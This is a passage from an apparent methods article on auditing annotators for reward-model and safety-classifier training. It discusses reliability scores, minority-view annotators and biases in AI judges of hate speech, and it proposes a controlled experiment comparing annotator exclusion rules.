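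These results show that treating all labels equally is not always best, but they are weaker evidence that knowing who is reliable helps. The full method classed 29% of the MultiPref pairs as ties and dropped them, compared with 12% under ordinary voting, so some of the gain may come from removing contested pairs. Removing pairs by stated confidence only partly tests this, because it removes different pairs. A better comparison would drop the same number of pairs, choosing those with the closest votes.

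The second dataset, HelpSteer2, raises a similar doubt. It doesn't identify annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated the first labels of all pairs as one annotator's, the second labels as another's, and so on. They found systematic differences between these positions, and the method still helped, even though the labels in one position may come from different people.

Huang and colleagues found that most annotators with reliability scores below 0.4 had labelled very few pairs, so a rule excluding everyone below that score would mostly have removed people because they had too little data.

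The method also assumes one true preference per pair, so it can underrate annotators who share a consistent minority view. In the earlier example of five annotators and six cases, the two minority annotators agree with the majority on only 6 of the 15 pairs of cases. If the method took the majority's order as the truth, they would look less reliable than annotators who chose by coin toss, who would match that order on about half the pairs.

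Ghafouri and colleagues propose filtering by annotators' self-consistency, which would not penalise a minority for having a different order. They suggest excluding annotators below a consistency threshold, excluding cases on which most annotators are inconsistent, or giving both less weight. They also suggest making the reward model more uncertain about such cases, so that training can treat them more cautiously.

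### AI judges as annotators

The evidence so far suggests that AI judges are better at ordering cases than at applying a human threshold.

In *Rating the Raters*, nine language models answered the ten questions of the Measuring Hate Speech corpus for 5,990 comments. The scale built from their answers ordered the comments similarly to the human scale (a correlation of 0.92). But all nine models were stricter than the median human on 70 reference comments. Across a wider set of 33 models, more capable models tended to be less strict (a correlation of 0.52 between capability and leniency), so replacing a judge with a newer model could shift the threshold. A developer could use such judges to form pairs, but would need to recalibrate them against people before applying a fixed cut-off to their scores.

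Even the order in which a judge ranks comments can depend on which group the comments are about. Every model flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. A judge could therefore give different scores to two equally hateful comments about different groups. Comparing pairs of comments scored by the same judge would not remove this difference, because it arises within that judge's own scores.

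Reversing the order of the questions also made four of the nine models significantly less inclined to give the more hateful answers. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring answers were 1.84 times as high in the original order as in the reversed one.

High agreement among AI judges didn't guarantee a working scale. Krippendorff's alpha for the question about violence was 0.758, but the thresholds between its answer options were out of order. Models with similar training may share mistakes, which would raise H without making the order more accurate. An audit should therefore calculate H between AI judges and people, as well as among the AI judges.

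### The missing experiment

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used Mokken's checks to select or weight annotators and then measured the accuracy of the resulting reward model or safety classifier. Mishra and colleagues did not train a model on their recommendations either.

A suitable experiment could have 100 annotators score a common set of 500 cases, with enough severe ones, and then label 10,000 other cases with three annotators each. For the reward model, each of these cases would be a pair of replies that the same annotator scores. The researchers would run the audit on the common set and train on the other labels, so that no label served both purposes. They would compare:

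- all annotators, weighted equally
- all annotators, weighted by H
- the ten with the lowest H excluded
- the ten with the lowest average kappa excluded
- ten random annotators excluded
- separate outputs for any groups that the audit finds

Each version should use the same number of labels, and the researchers should repeat each training run several times, because the gains may be only a few percentage points. They should do this for a reward model trained on pairs, a classifier with a fixed cut-off, and a model that predicts average scores.

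Each model should be tested against labels from experts and from a fresh sample of the public, with separate results for each harm category and for borderline cases. If the researchers instead tested against the majority view of the annotators they kept, excluding dissenters could improve the result even if the dissenters were right. Adding simulated annotators of known types, such as a guesser, a very lenient annotator and a coherent minority, would also help show which types each exclusion rule removes.

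If annotators differ mainly in strictness, excluding by H should work better for the reward model than excluding by kappa, which would remove annotators like B. For the classifier with a fixed cut-off, excluding by kappa at that cut-off should work better. If excluding by H worked no better than excluding annotators at random, developers would have little reason to use H to choose training labels.
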